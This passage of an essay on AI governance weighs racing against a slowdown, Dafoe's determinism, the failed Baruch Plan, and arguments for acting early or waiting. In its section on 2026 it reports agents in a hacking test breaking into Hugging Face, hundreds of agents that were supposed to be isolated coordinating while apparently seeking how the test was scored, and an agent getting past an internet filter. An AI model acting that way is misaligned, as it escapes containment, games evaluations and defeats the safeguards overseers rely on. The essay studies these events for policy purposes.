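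Racing causes an average loss of 46 points: 0.4 × 100 from the risk of takeover, plus 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 from the risk that the rival wins and keeps control of its AGI. Under the slowdown, the average loss is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50, or 70 points, if the rival cheats, and 10 points if the agreement holds. The slowdown's overall average loss is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 10, or 28 points, so it is much better than racing.

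Now suppose that alignment is ten times easier, so the two takeover risks are 4 percent and 1 percent. Racing loses 13.6 points and the slowdown loses 16.3, so the coalition should race, even though a slowdown still reduces the risk of takeover by the same proportion when the agreement holds. The main danger is now the rival's victory, which is more likely if the rival can cheat.

| Assumptions | Loss from racing | Loss from a slowdown |
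|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | 46.0 | 28.0 |
| Easy alignment | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| Easy alignment, 20% chance of cheating | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Easy alignment, 60% chance of finishing first | 23.2 | 16.3 |
| Easy alignment, rival's victory costs 10 points | 5.9 | 4.8 |

Each of the last three rows changes one more answer, and each makes the slowdown better again, whether the change is better inspections, a smaller lead or a less frightening rival. The example also leaves out war. If racing added a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as a takeover, its loss under easy alignment would rise to about 18 points, and the slowdown would be better without any other change.

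## Who can choose the environment

Ranking development environments is useful only if more than one is still reachable (premise 3) and somebody can influence which one arises (premise 4). Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who compared AI governance to building a city, has given a reason to doubt both. In his academic work on technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes history more than people's choices do, he argued that military and economic competition settles the broad direction of change, whatever most people would prefer. But he does not think effort is pointless. He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

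### How competition narrows the options

Dafoe explained the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He begins by observing that history is not simply the sum of what people try to do. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead. Some trends continued even though they hurt people. Farming, for example, spread even though it probably left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

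Scholars who study inventions up close see rival designs, dead ends and people arguing about what to build, so they tend to stress human choice. Dafoe thinks they are right at that scale. To show what they can miss, he imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The colleague cannot say how the Moon moves the water, but the pattern is real and needs a mechanism to explain it.

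Dafoe's mechanism is selection at several levels. A few people can build almost anything they like for a while, but they need resources to spread it, so it has to survive economic competition. A rich society can still lose a war to its neighbour, so its way of life has to survive military competition too. When one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others can refuse for a time but must eventually adopt it or lose ground. Dafoe answers the old argument that technology merely opens a door by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". MacInnes and colleagues, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), conclude more bleakly that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

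Competition can have this effect without any fighting. Governments adopt weapons because they can imagine losing a war without them, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. This reliance on foresight makes the theory hard to test. If officials fund AI because they fear falling behind, a critic can attribute the funding to their ideology instead of to competition, as Dafoe acknowledges.

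He therefore looked for a society that had clearly chosen the less competitive option, and found one in Japan. The Tokugawa rulers, who held power for 200 to 250 years, brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns until, in Dafoe's telling, the skill was lost. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that Japan could wait so long because it was an island. A state on the open steppe would have come under pressure much sooner.

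Applied to AI, the argument is that a company that spends half its computing power on safety will lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies will lose power to one that doesn't. On this view, careful developers may exist for a while, but they will not build AGI.

### Whether selection leaves time to choose

If competition always produced the same result, the process would not be path-dependent. Early decisions might change how and when that result came about, but *s*, the share of an early shift that survives, would fall towards zero, and premises 1 and 3 would both fail.

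Dafoe partly agrees with this view. He thinks many claims of path dependence in technology are "probably overstated", including the claim that electric cars or wind power could have won much earlier with more investment. In AI, some basic ideas behind neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would probably have made the breakthroughs soon anyway.

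But selection takes time, and premise 1 only requires decisions to last until developers build AGI. Suppose that each year competition has a 5 percent chance of ending an agreement to go slowly. The agreement then has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, but almost no chance of lasting 200 (about 0.004 percent). If the annual chance is 50 percent, the agreement has only a 3 percent chance of lasting five years. A determinist could therefore be right that competition will end the agreement within two centuries, but wrong that it will do so within five years.

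AI is probably closer to the steppe than to Tokugawa Japan, because companies can compare their models within days of a release. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted less than two and a half years.

Competition also affects some dimensions of the environment more than others. A developer that moves slowly falls further behind every month. Security against theft protects a developer's lead, so competition partly encourages it. A board's or public agency's power to stop a project may have little effect on the project's speed until it is used. Dafoe's example of electricity in Britain fits this pattern. Britain kept local power stations, which suited its decentralised politics, until their extra cost became excessive around the Second World War and the country moved to a national grid. Premise 3 is therefore easier to believe for control, security and light inspection than for a much slower pace.

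Some critics reject the determinism itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that people choose both what to invent and what to adopt, and cites Alex Roland's *War and Technology* for the view that military inventions are not inevitable. This does not quite answer Dafoe, who thinks competition takes away the choice at adoption. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic stories among people who agree on little else: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the technology investor Marc Andreessen, and DAIR, a research institute that stresses community resistance to harmful AI. A common complaint is that such stories discourage citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that people with a naive picture of what is possible will waste effort pushing where the system pushes back equally hard.

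### Where Dafoe thinks choice remains

One opportunity to choose comes before a society makes a very large investment. Dafoe would have people ask then whether the investment will make it harder to change course later. American cities that spread out for the car, for example, cannot easily become dense again. For AI, the question applies to data centres and power stations that companies have planned but not yet built.

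People can also do safety work that the market would not pay for in time, which Dafoe compares to inventing the seatbelt before the car. Some safety work would have happened soon anyway. For example, researchers worried about AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies needed something like it to make their products usable, so without those researchers it might have arrived only about two years later than it did. Research on models that deceive their developers may be a better choice, since the problem might not appear until the critical period, when it would be too late for the market to respond.

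To change the order in which technologies arrive, someone must find two viable paths and predict where each leads. Dafoe considers both tasks hard. In the first, they would be looking for viable paths when investors are already searching for the next viable step. The two requirements restate premises 3 and 5.

Dafoe also thinks a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments. He gives this as a reason for joining DeepMind, whose leaders he praises. Because he works for them, this is weak evidence that they would choose well, but his general claim does not depend on his praise.

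His largest exception is coordination. Selection works because one group can gain by doing what the others refuse to do. If all the serious competitors hold back together, competition no longer forces any of them to go ahead. Dafoe calls global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient condition for a good outcome, because a coordinated world could use imperfectly aligned AI only where it was safe. He hopes AI itself might help. Two governments could each send an AI negotiator into a sealed system that releases only a proposed deal, so neither would have to reveal its secrets to the other. Each would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system.

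### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

Governments have tried this kind of coordination once before, with nuclear weapons, which many people thought could end civilisation. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied that attempt for lessons about AI.

In January 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to propose a way of controlling atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspecting national programmes would not be enough. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous work. Countries could still run ordinary power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.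 The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, and Baruch made the plan harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Baruch announced the plan on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the plan revolutionary.

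Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their own within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations went on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

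The order of the steps in Baruch's plan would have been an obstacle no matter who drafted it. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, remarked that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to disclose information about both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspection posed a similar problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where to aim a preventive attack.

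Neither the Soviet nor the American government wanted international control of atomic energy very much. By late 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda at talks in Moscow that December. Many American officials thought their atomic monopoly would last for years and give them leverage in other disputes. By mid-1946, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

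Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They found many mistakes, including Baruch's focus on the veto, which would have meant little once a country had broken the treaty. He also wrote his own plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. But they doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the scheme. Suppose success needed a willing Stalin, a willing Washington and a workable order of steps, each with an independent 20 percent chance. The chance of all three would be 0.8 percent. Perfect drafting would guarantee a workable order of steps but raise the overall chance to only 4 percent.

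Historians have imagined other outcomes, though most require a very different world. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe write that an agreement might have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally powerful, or had quarrelled less over Europe and Asia. It is less clear that Roosevelt would have done better than Truman. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. These judgements rest mainly on American records, because historians have had much less Soviet evidence.

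The case supports Dafoe's view of competition only up to a point. From 1945 to 1949 the United States alone had atomic weapons. Several generals wanted to use them to stop the Soviet programme, but Truman did not, partly, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, because the American public was weary of war. In August 1946 Congress also settled who would run the atomic programme at home, after a long fight over how much power the military should have. So Americans still had some important choices even though international control was probably out of reach. Some of the plan's ideas also survived. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits it with a legacy in nuclear safeguards, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957.

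AI looks harder to control than nuclear weapons in several ways. Private companies build it, and it already has great commercial value. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being militarily useful. No event has demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. In other ways, AI looks easier to control. The great powers know much more about each other than they did in 1946, and the United States and China have less incompatible economic systems than the rivals of the early Cold War.

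### What each actor can move

Company leaders have the most direct control over security, outside inspection and whether to delay a release. They can admit an outside evaluator immediately, without anyone else's approval. But investors and boards can replace them, and competition limits how much any one company can slow down alone.

Staff at AI companies have scarce skills and know what their company is doing. They can make it harder for managers to ignore a danger, and can tell outsiders about it. But they find it hard to act together. The atomic scientists of 1945 formed organisations that gave the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control much of its public support. But they split over the bill to govern atomic energy at home, with Oppenheimer and other senior figures opposed to most of the rank and file. The historian Barton Bernstein found that they spent far more effort on civilian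 control at home than on examining the plans for international control. People who resign from an AI company in protest are likely to be the most worried, so those who remain may be less inclined to object.

The American government can influence more dimensions of the environment than anyone else. It can merge projects, require inspections, limit chip sales and decide who has authority over a dangerous system. But fear of losing to China discourages it from slowing the work, and officials in different parts of the government often have different goals. Truman passed over his own experts and gave Baruch the power to make policy, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Truman soon regretted the decision. The government's choice of environment would likewise depend partly on which officials made it and what else they were trying to achieve at the time.

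Only China's leaders can agree to inspections in Chinese data centres, so they have as much influence over relations between states as the Americans do. They can also narrow the American lead by investing in domestic chips. Judging by the weaker side's position in 1946, they might hesitate to agree because a freeze could make their disadvantage permanent and inspectors would see exactly how large it was. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that equal powers find a fair bargain more easily, a smaller American lead might help the negotiations even though it would make the race closer.

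States that hold parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, can influence how many projects reach the frontier and how fast. Most of them depend on the United States for their security, so a threat against it is hard to believe. Withholding supplies also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. The United States once relied on a similar bottleneck when it tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in mining technology to manage without that uranium, but the Soviet bomb came years earlier than most American planners expected.

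The public can change what politicians are willing to risk, but its attention is brief and it can settle on the wrong idea. In the 1940s, many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal and loyal officials could guard. Scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was already public, but this had little effect, and opponents of international control kept using the idea of a secret.

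Premise 4 is therefore most likely to hold for changes that one actor can make alone, such as better security or an on-site inspector. A large change in pace requires several of these actors to act at about the same time, which happens rarely and mostly after a shock.

### Whether 2026 was a critical juncture

Zaidi and Dafoe found that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and there is a sense that normal politics has failed. Between July and September 2026, AI came closer to meeting these conditions than it had before.

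From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

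OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

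In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, the only one a company can carry out alone. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies did not need to slow down together. Axios reported that President Trump rejected AI guardrails, saying that the country needed only a strong and smart president.

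Another incident followed on 20 September, when, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for October. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Four days later Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

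In about eleven weeks, company leaders changed their positions on inspection and their willingness to delay, and relations between two governments changed slightly. The pace of development changed much less. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute, which combines gains from more hardware and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a two-week pause corresponds to about 9 percent growth in effective compute, and a six-week pause to about 30 percent.

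The evidence from the following months was mixed. Anthropic's training delay in November was a real sacrifice, and no new break-in explained it. But the American government tightened its chip controls the same month, so the dialogue had not stopped it from trying to widen its lead. The new Democratic Congress might turn some of the voluntary promises into law or spend its time on other matters.

Governments start talks when they intend to change course, but also when they only want to appear to, so an announcement of talks is not reliable evidence that they will change. In 1946, the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy within weeks of the Moscow meeting, but by the summer neither superpower expected anything from it.

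Some events are much stronger evidence than others that the changes of 2026 will last, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance that they will last is 20 percent, and that a US-China dialogue was 90 percent likely to begin if they will and 60 percent likely if they won't. The start of the dialogue then raises the chance to only 27 percent. Now suppose instead that each country lets the other's inspectors into a large data centre, which is 20 percent likely if the changes will last and 2 percent likely if they won't. That would raise the chance from 20 percent to 71 percent.

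A good test of the companies is whether embedded evaluators can publish a finding their host dislikes, and whether they are still there a year after the last serious incident. A delay would be stronger evidence if it came while a rival was about to take the lead. The tests for the accord are whether any company changes its plans because an auditor objects, and whether Congress gives auditors legal powers. A good sign for the dialogue would be one government telling the other about an accident it could have hidden.

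Even if all of this fades, 2026 may not have been the only opportunity. Genewein and colleagues, including Dafoe, think AI might bring a series of transformative changes instead of one, in which case there could be several periods when choices matter more than usual. They suggest tracking how far AI has automated AI research, a modest step that they think could help people forecast progress and perhaps steer it.

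## Acting early or waiting

Even someone with influence over the development environment has to know which changes to make. Premise 5 is the claim that people can know this well enough in advance, and the best-known reason to doubt it comes from the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, the technology is part of ordinary life, and controlling it has become expensive and slow. He gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Even with full power over the future of the car, the commission would presumably have concentrated on reducing dust, because it did not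 foresee the more serious problems.

In the formula for early effort, the dilemma is a trade-off between two terms. The amount by which an effort can shift the environment, *d*, starts large and shrinks over time, while the chance of pushing in the right direction, *c*, starts low and rises. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and do little harm if they are wrong. Most people in the AI debate would accept this advice, but they disagree about which decisions fit it.

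### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball's warning that regulation invites path dependency is part of a longer argument he made to Wiblin in September 2025. Part of that argument is that nobody yet knows what form the technology will take. Developers want AI systems that pick up new skills on the job, as a person can learn to drive an unfamiliar digger by trying the controls, and Ball does not want to assume how they will achieve this. They might give a model an enormous working memory, in which case he thinks the rules would need little change. Or they might find a method that lets a model update its own weights as it works. A test before release would then reveal much less about how the model behaves a month later, and the rules would have to be quite different.

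He also expects AGI to change government itself, so he sees little sense in extending ageing institutions to cover it before anyone knows what new kinds of institution are possible. And he fears that a regulator founded to prevent catastrophes would end up serving other purposes, because teachers or therapists whose jobs were threatened would press it to protect those jobs. He mentions that Nevada and Illinois have banned chatbots from providing mental health services. But legislatures passed those laws, so they show that such groups have influence, not that the groups would capture a safety agency.

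Ball's standard of proof is also high. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that he would bet on his view of the future in financial markets, but that 60 or 70 percent confidence is not enough to recommend policies that affect many people. In the formula, any confidence above 50 percent gives a positive expected gain, so his standard needs a further assumption, for instance that a wrong rule does more harm than a right rule does good. If it did three times as much harm, acting would have a positive expected gain only above 75 percent confidence.

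He makes exceptions for well-defined problems. For example, quantum computers would break existing encryption, so the US government already has standards for encryption that would resist them. He would also act early on biosecurity, cybersecurity, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, because these help in almost any future.

His own change of position is an example of learning by waiting. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, partly because OpenAI's o1 model, which appeared within about a month of SB 1047's final amendments, convinced him that superhuman coding or mathematics was in sight. He thinks the delay did little harm, since SB 1047 would not have prevented any catastrophe in the meantime. But one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters. Wiblin also pointed out that governments might miss the deadline,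 that they could learn by trying rules early, and that the situation may never be stable enough for there to be a perfect moment to act.

### How Ball's view has changed

By June 2026 Ball was asking for new institutions. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that an executive order signed that month, officially to set up voluntary testing of frontier models, had in practice created compulsory licensing. The administration had withdrawn public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears. OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. According to a summary by SmarterX, Ball proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, with government-certified auditors checking each company against its own published safety framework.

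Ball's position changed less than this suggests. In 2025 he already favoured private supervisors overseen by the government, and had borrowed an idea from banking, where an official can tell a bank to look into something that breaks no rule but might become a serious problem. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he also showed interest in a letter from the Federal Trade Commission that would assure AI companies that a narrow agreement to slow down would not count as a cartel. He has become more willing to start building, but still dislikes a central regulator.

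The alternative to early rules had also changed. In 2025, the government mostly held back. By June 2026, according to Ball, it was deciding case by case which models people could use, under standards it planned to keep classified. As klevanoff pointed out in 2017, one adviser's decision to wait does not make anyone else wait.

Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, so he now has a stake in how governments supervise AI companies, though he argued for waiting before he took the job. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he wrote that he expects companies to make some of the most important decisions themselves. A law that applies only when a model is released might have looked sensible in 2023, but it now looks badly aimed, because it will come too late if companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them.

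### Building institutions before they are needed

Charlotte Stix started from the same uncertainty as Ball but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Foundations for the Future*, she observed that even experts disagree about how AI will develop, so nobody can say which rules governments will need. But when something unexpected happens, governments often turn to existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than creating new ones. An institution founded today will therefore probably have to deal with problems its founders never considered, which is why Stix regards its design as a critical path dependency.

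Her framework covers an institution's purpose, its member countries, and its staff and equipment. Equipment affects who has power, because an agency that cannot test AI systems itself has to rely on others, often the companies, to tell it what is technically possible, and they can then shape the rules to suit themselves. Membership matters because a coordinating body tends to promote what its members have in common, and outsiders may feel forced to join on terms that do not suit them.

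Stix deliberately avoids judging which design is best, so her paper better supports the idea that early institutional choices matter than the idea that anyone knows which choices are right.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined one of these choices in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?*, drawing on the history of other international regimes. A single international organisation would have more political power than many small ones and would avoid duplicated work. But it might be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. With several organisations, countries can choose whichever suits them, which can weaken the rules but can also help countries get around a body that has stopped working. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation.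 They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and advised monitoring whether the separate bodies began to coordinate by themselves.

Their conclusion leaves the decision about as uncertain as the one over merging AGI projects. The separate bodies, like the projects, could still merge later, which is a reason to wait even for people who support regulation.

### Starting with low stakes

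In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 meeting of the non-profit Foresight Institute, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended early cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes. They suggested developing shared frameworks, teaching materials and benchmarks, which would create precedents for harder negotiations. They also recommended building a community of experts and decision-makers who trusted each other and could coordinate quickly in a crisis. They thought that plans made five to ten years before a power struggle over AGI could change how the struggle went.

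Other judgements in the white paper show how hard it is to see that far ahead. Duettmann and colleagues thought AI development was becoming cheaper and more widely accessible, and cited a 2017 survey that found 45 projects trying to build AGI. Because nobody knew what hardware AGI would require, they doubted that anyone could reliably monitor every developer. By 2025 only a few companies could afford frontier training, and the main plans for inspection relied on data centres being too large to hide. A treaty written in 2018 for dozens of small laboratories would have suited this industry poorly, although more efficient algorithms may yet justify their doubts.

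Their advice about low-stakes cooperation did not depend on that forecast. A shared benchmark, or a Chinese official who knows which American to call, would have been useful whether or not the forecast was right. But cooperation on such small matters might not set a precedent for anything important. A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing on a benchmark, so its agreement is little evidence of whether it would admit foreign inspectors.

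It may also be too late to start five to ten years before AGI. If there is an even chance of AGI by the end of 2029, as Kokotajlo estimated, that would have meant starting between 2019 and 2024.

### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality*, published by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock in April 2026, tries to avoid the choice between acting and waiting. It recommends holding off on heavy regulation for now while spending freely on governments' ability to regulate well later. The paper assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what the best rules would be. It argues that a technology with large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that takes years, so a government that waits until the need is obvious will lack qualified people to respond.

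Winter and Bullock give two examples of legislation that new technology made outdated. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than 6 million dollars. Changing the limit would have required a new law, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update such definitions.

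Most of what they propose is modest. Companies would report sensitive information to a federal agency and publish the rest, and independent auditors would later check both. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would also extend whistleblower protections, since SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves catastrophic risks. Governments would test models, help companies protect their weights, and hire more experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve of specialists for emergencies. Some rules could take effect only under certain conditions, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in testing.

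"Radical" refers to how much they would spend. They think a measure with a 95 percent chance of wasting the money is still worth funding, because the other 5 percent is a chance to improve the most important transition in history. That reasoning works for money but less well for political attention, which is scarcer and which the same legislators need for other AI laws.

Winter and Bullock also apply the argument to deregulation. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected, would have been hard to reverse. They think Congress should override state laws only after it has decided on a federal approach. Ball's concern that early rules will persist also applies to an early law that blocks rules.

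### Whether capacity is neutral

This plan is attractive because people who disagree about nearly everything else could support it. Winter and Bullock argue that a prepared government would run Aschenbrenner's project better if the project proved necessary, and would be more likely to find an alternative if it did not. Some kinds of capacity would help in both cases, but the plan as a whole is less neutral than it looks.

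A government with more capacity to intervene may intervene more often. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that hiring experts and collecting reports are not powers likely to be abused. The executive order of June 2026 is a difficult case for them because, on Ball's account, a testing programme that companies were supposed to join voluntarily soon affected which models the public could use. A supporter of capacity-building could reply that officials with more experience and clearer legal authority would have acted less abruptly. Both interpretations are plausible, and one episode is not enough to decide between them.

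Whoever takes office next will also inherit the capacity, as happened with the AI safety institutes. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock do not propose broader emergency powers. A power to make a company change a dangerous model could also help a government punish that company over a contract. Winter and Bullock prefer laws forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They select the kinds of capacity that they think protect citizens without making it equally easy to threaten them. The selection is sensible, but other people would disagree about which kinds qualify.

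What an agency learns to measure influences what it can regulate. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office decide many details, but its rules for general-purpose AI apply to models rather than to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. An agency that has spent five years collecting reports on models will find models easier to regulate than companies, even if companies would be a better target.

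The plan is least neutral in what it allows while governments prepare. Companies keep building data centres, and some publish model weights that nobody can recall. For those who want a halt, such as Barnett and Scher, a plan designed to have a negligible effect on innovation lets the most important option become harder every month. Winter and Bullock are open about thinking that a treaty against frontier development would be bad policy, and they presume that new technologies usually bring a net benefit.

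They argue that supporters of a halt should back capacity-building because a halt has no realistic chance of happening soon. This is right if the two don't compete, and Barnett and Scher's off switch is a kind of capacity. But legislators who have just funded a testing institute may feel that they have dealt with AI for the year.

### Acting and waiting in numbers

Whether to act now or wait depends on how quickly people learn and how quickly they lose influence. Suppose that acting now would raise the chance of a good environment by 10 percentage points if the people acting are right about the direction, and lower it by 10 points if they are wrong. If they are 60 percent confident that they are right, their expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points.

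If they wait, they will be 90 percent confident but able to move the chance by only 2 points. The expected gain is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2, or 1.6 points, slightly less than the 2 points expected from acting now. Waiting would be better if they could still move the chance by more than 2.5 points, because at 2.5 points the expected gain is 0.8 × 2.5, or 2 points.

Those figures rest on an optimistic assumption about how much people would learn by waiting. More time will probably show whether AI systems can update their own weights, but it may not settle how likely they are to escape control. Wiblin remarked that people still disagree about that after discussing it at enormous length. If waiting raised confidence only to 70 percent, the gain from waiting would fall to 0.8 points, and late influence would have to exceed 5 points for waiting to be the better choice. AGI might also arrive during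 the wait. A 25 percent chance of this would reduce the original gain to 1.2 points.

Now suppose people can undo half of an early mistake. Being wrong then means losing 5 points instead of 10, and the expected gain from acting now doubles to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4 points. Waiting would be better only if late influence exceeded 5 points.

This assumes that people undo only the mistakes. If a new government reverses half of whatever its predecessor did, good or bad, the gain from acting early falls to 1 point and waiting is better. So reversibility helps only to the extent that reviewers can tell good rules from bad ones. Suppose they judge correctly 90 percent of the time and halve the effect of any rule they think is bad. A good rule then gains 9.5 points on average and a bad one loses 5.5, for an overall gain of 3.5 points.

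In the same example, if capacity-building doubled late influence from 2 points to 4, waiting would gain 3.2 points, more than acting now without any way to correct mistakes. But the relevant figure is the chance that the officials who will use the capacity push in the right direction, not the chance that the people who argued for it would. If the officials do so only 60 percent of the time, the gain is 0.8 points.

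| Choice | Assumption | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Mistakes last | 2.0 |
| Act now | Half of a mistake can be undone | 4.0 |
| Act now | Half of any effect is undone, good or bad | 1.0 |
| Act now | Reviewers are right 90% of the time | 3.5 |
| Wait | Confidence rises to 90% | 1.6 |
| Wait | Confidence rises only to 70% | 0.8 |
| Wait | Confidence rises to 90%, but AGI has a 25% chance of arriving first | 1.2 |
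| Build capacity, then act | Officials are right 90% of the time | 3.2 |
| Build capacity, then act | Officials are right 60% of the time | 0.8 |

No single row is very reliable, but the pattern across them helps explain why Ball, Stix, and Winter and Bullock can all be reasonable. Ball mainly fears that mistakes will last. Stix thinks people will use whatever institutions exist when a surprise comes, so she gives more weight to late influence that depends on early work. Winter and Bullock's argument depends on future officials using their new abilities well.

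### What to do without knowing the direction

A few kinds of action do fairly well across most of these rows because they make mistakes easier to correct or help people learn faster.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A bad rule then no longer stays in force by default, because its supporters need a majority to renew it, rather than its opponents needing one to repeal it. This suits measures that depend on a guess about the technology, such as a compute threshold. But good rules expire too. In a Congress that passes 27 laws in a year, a useful AI law might lapse because nobody found time to renew it, and the result would resemble the row in which half of any effect disappears.

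A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force while they do. This avoids accidental expiry, and an agency can often change a definition without waiting for a new statute. The benefit depends on the quality of the review. In the invented example, a review raises the expected gain only if the reviewers are right more than 60 percent of the time, which is how often the original rule-makers were right. Companies with large legal departments will prepare for the review more thoroughly than anyone else, so the reviewers could easily be right less often than the rule-makers were.

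Transparency requirements have unusually wide support. Ball accepts them as an exception to his case for waiting, and Winter and Bullock put them near the top of their list. Published safety frameworks and incident reports would help both those who later want strict rules and those who hope to show that such rules are unnecessary. The danger is that companies will also reveal how capable their systems are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this can lead developers in a close race to take more risks. Disclosure rules should therefore require companies to publish mainly their precautions and accidents, and to send sensitive test results privately to a regulator.

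Verification researchers look for ways to check what a developer is doing without exposing its secrets. Two governments would need such methods for a slowdown or a halt, members of a joint project would need them to trust each other, and an auditor could use them inside a single company. The work takes years, so starting early is better than waiting. But researchers who start early have to guess what inspectors will need to verify. Most current proposals rely on counting chips and monitoring large data centres, so work on those methods could be wasted if algorithms become much more efficient.
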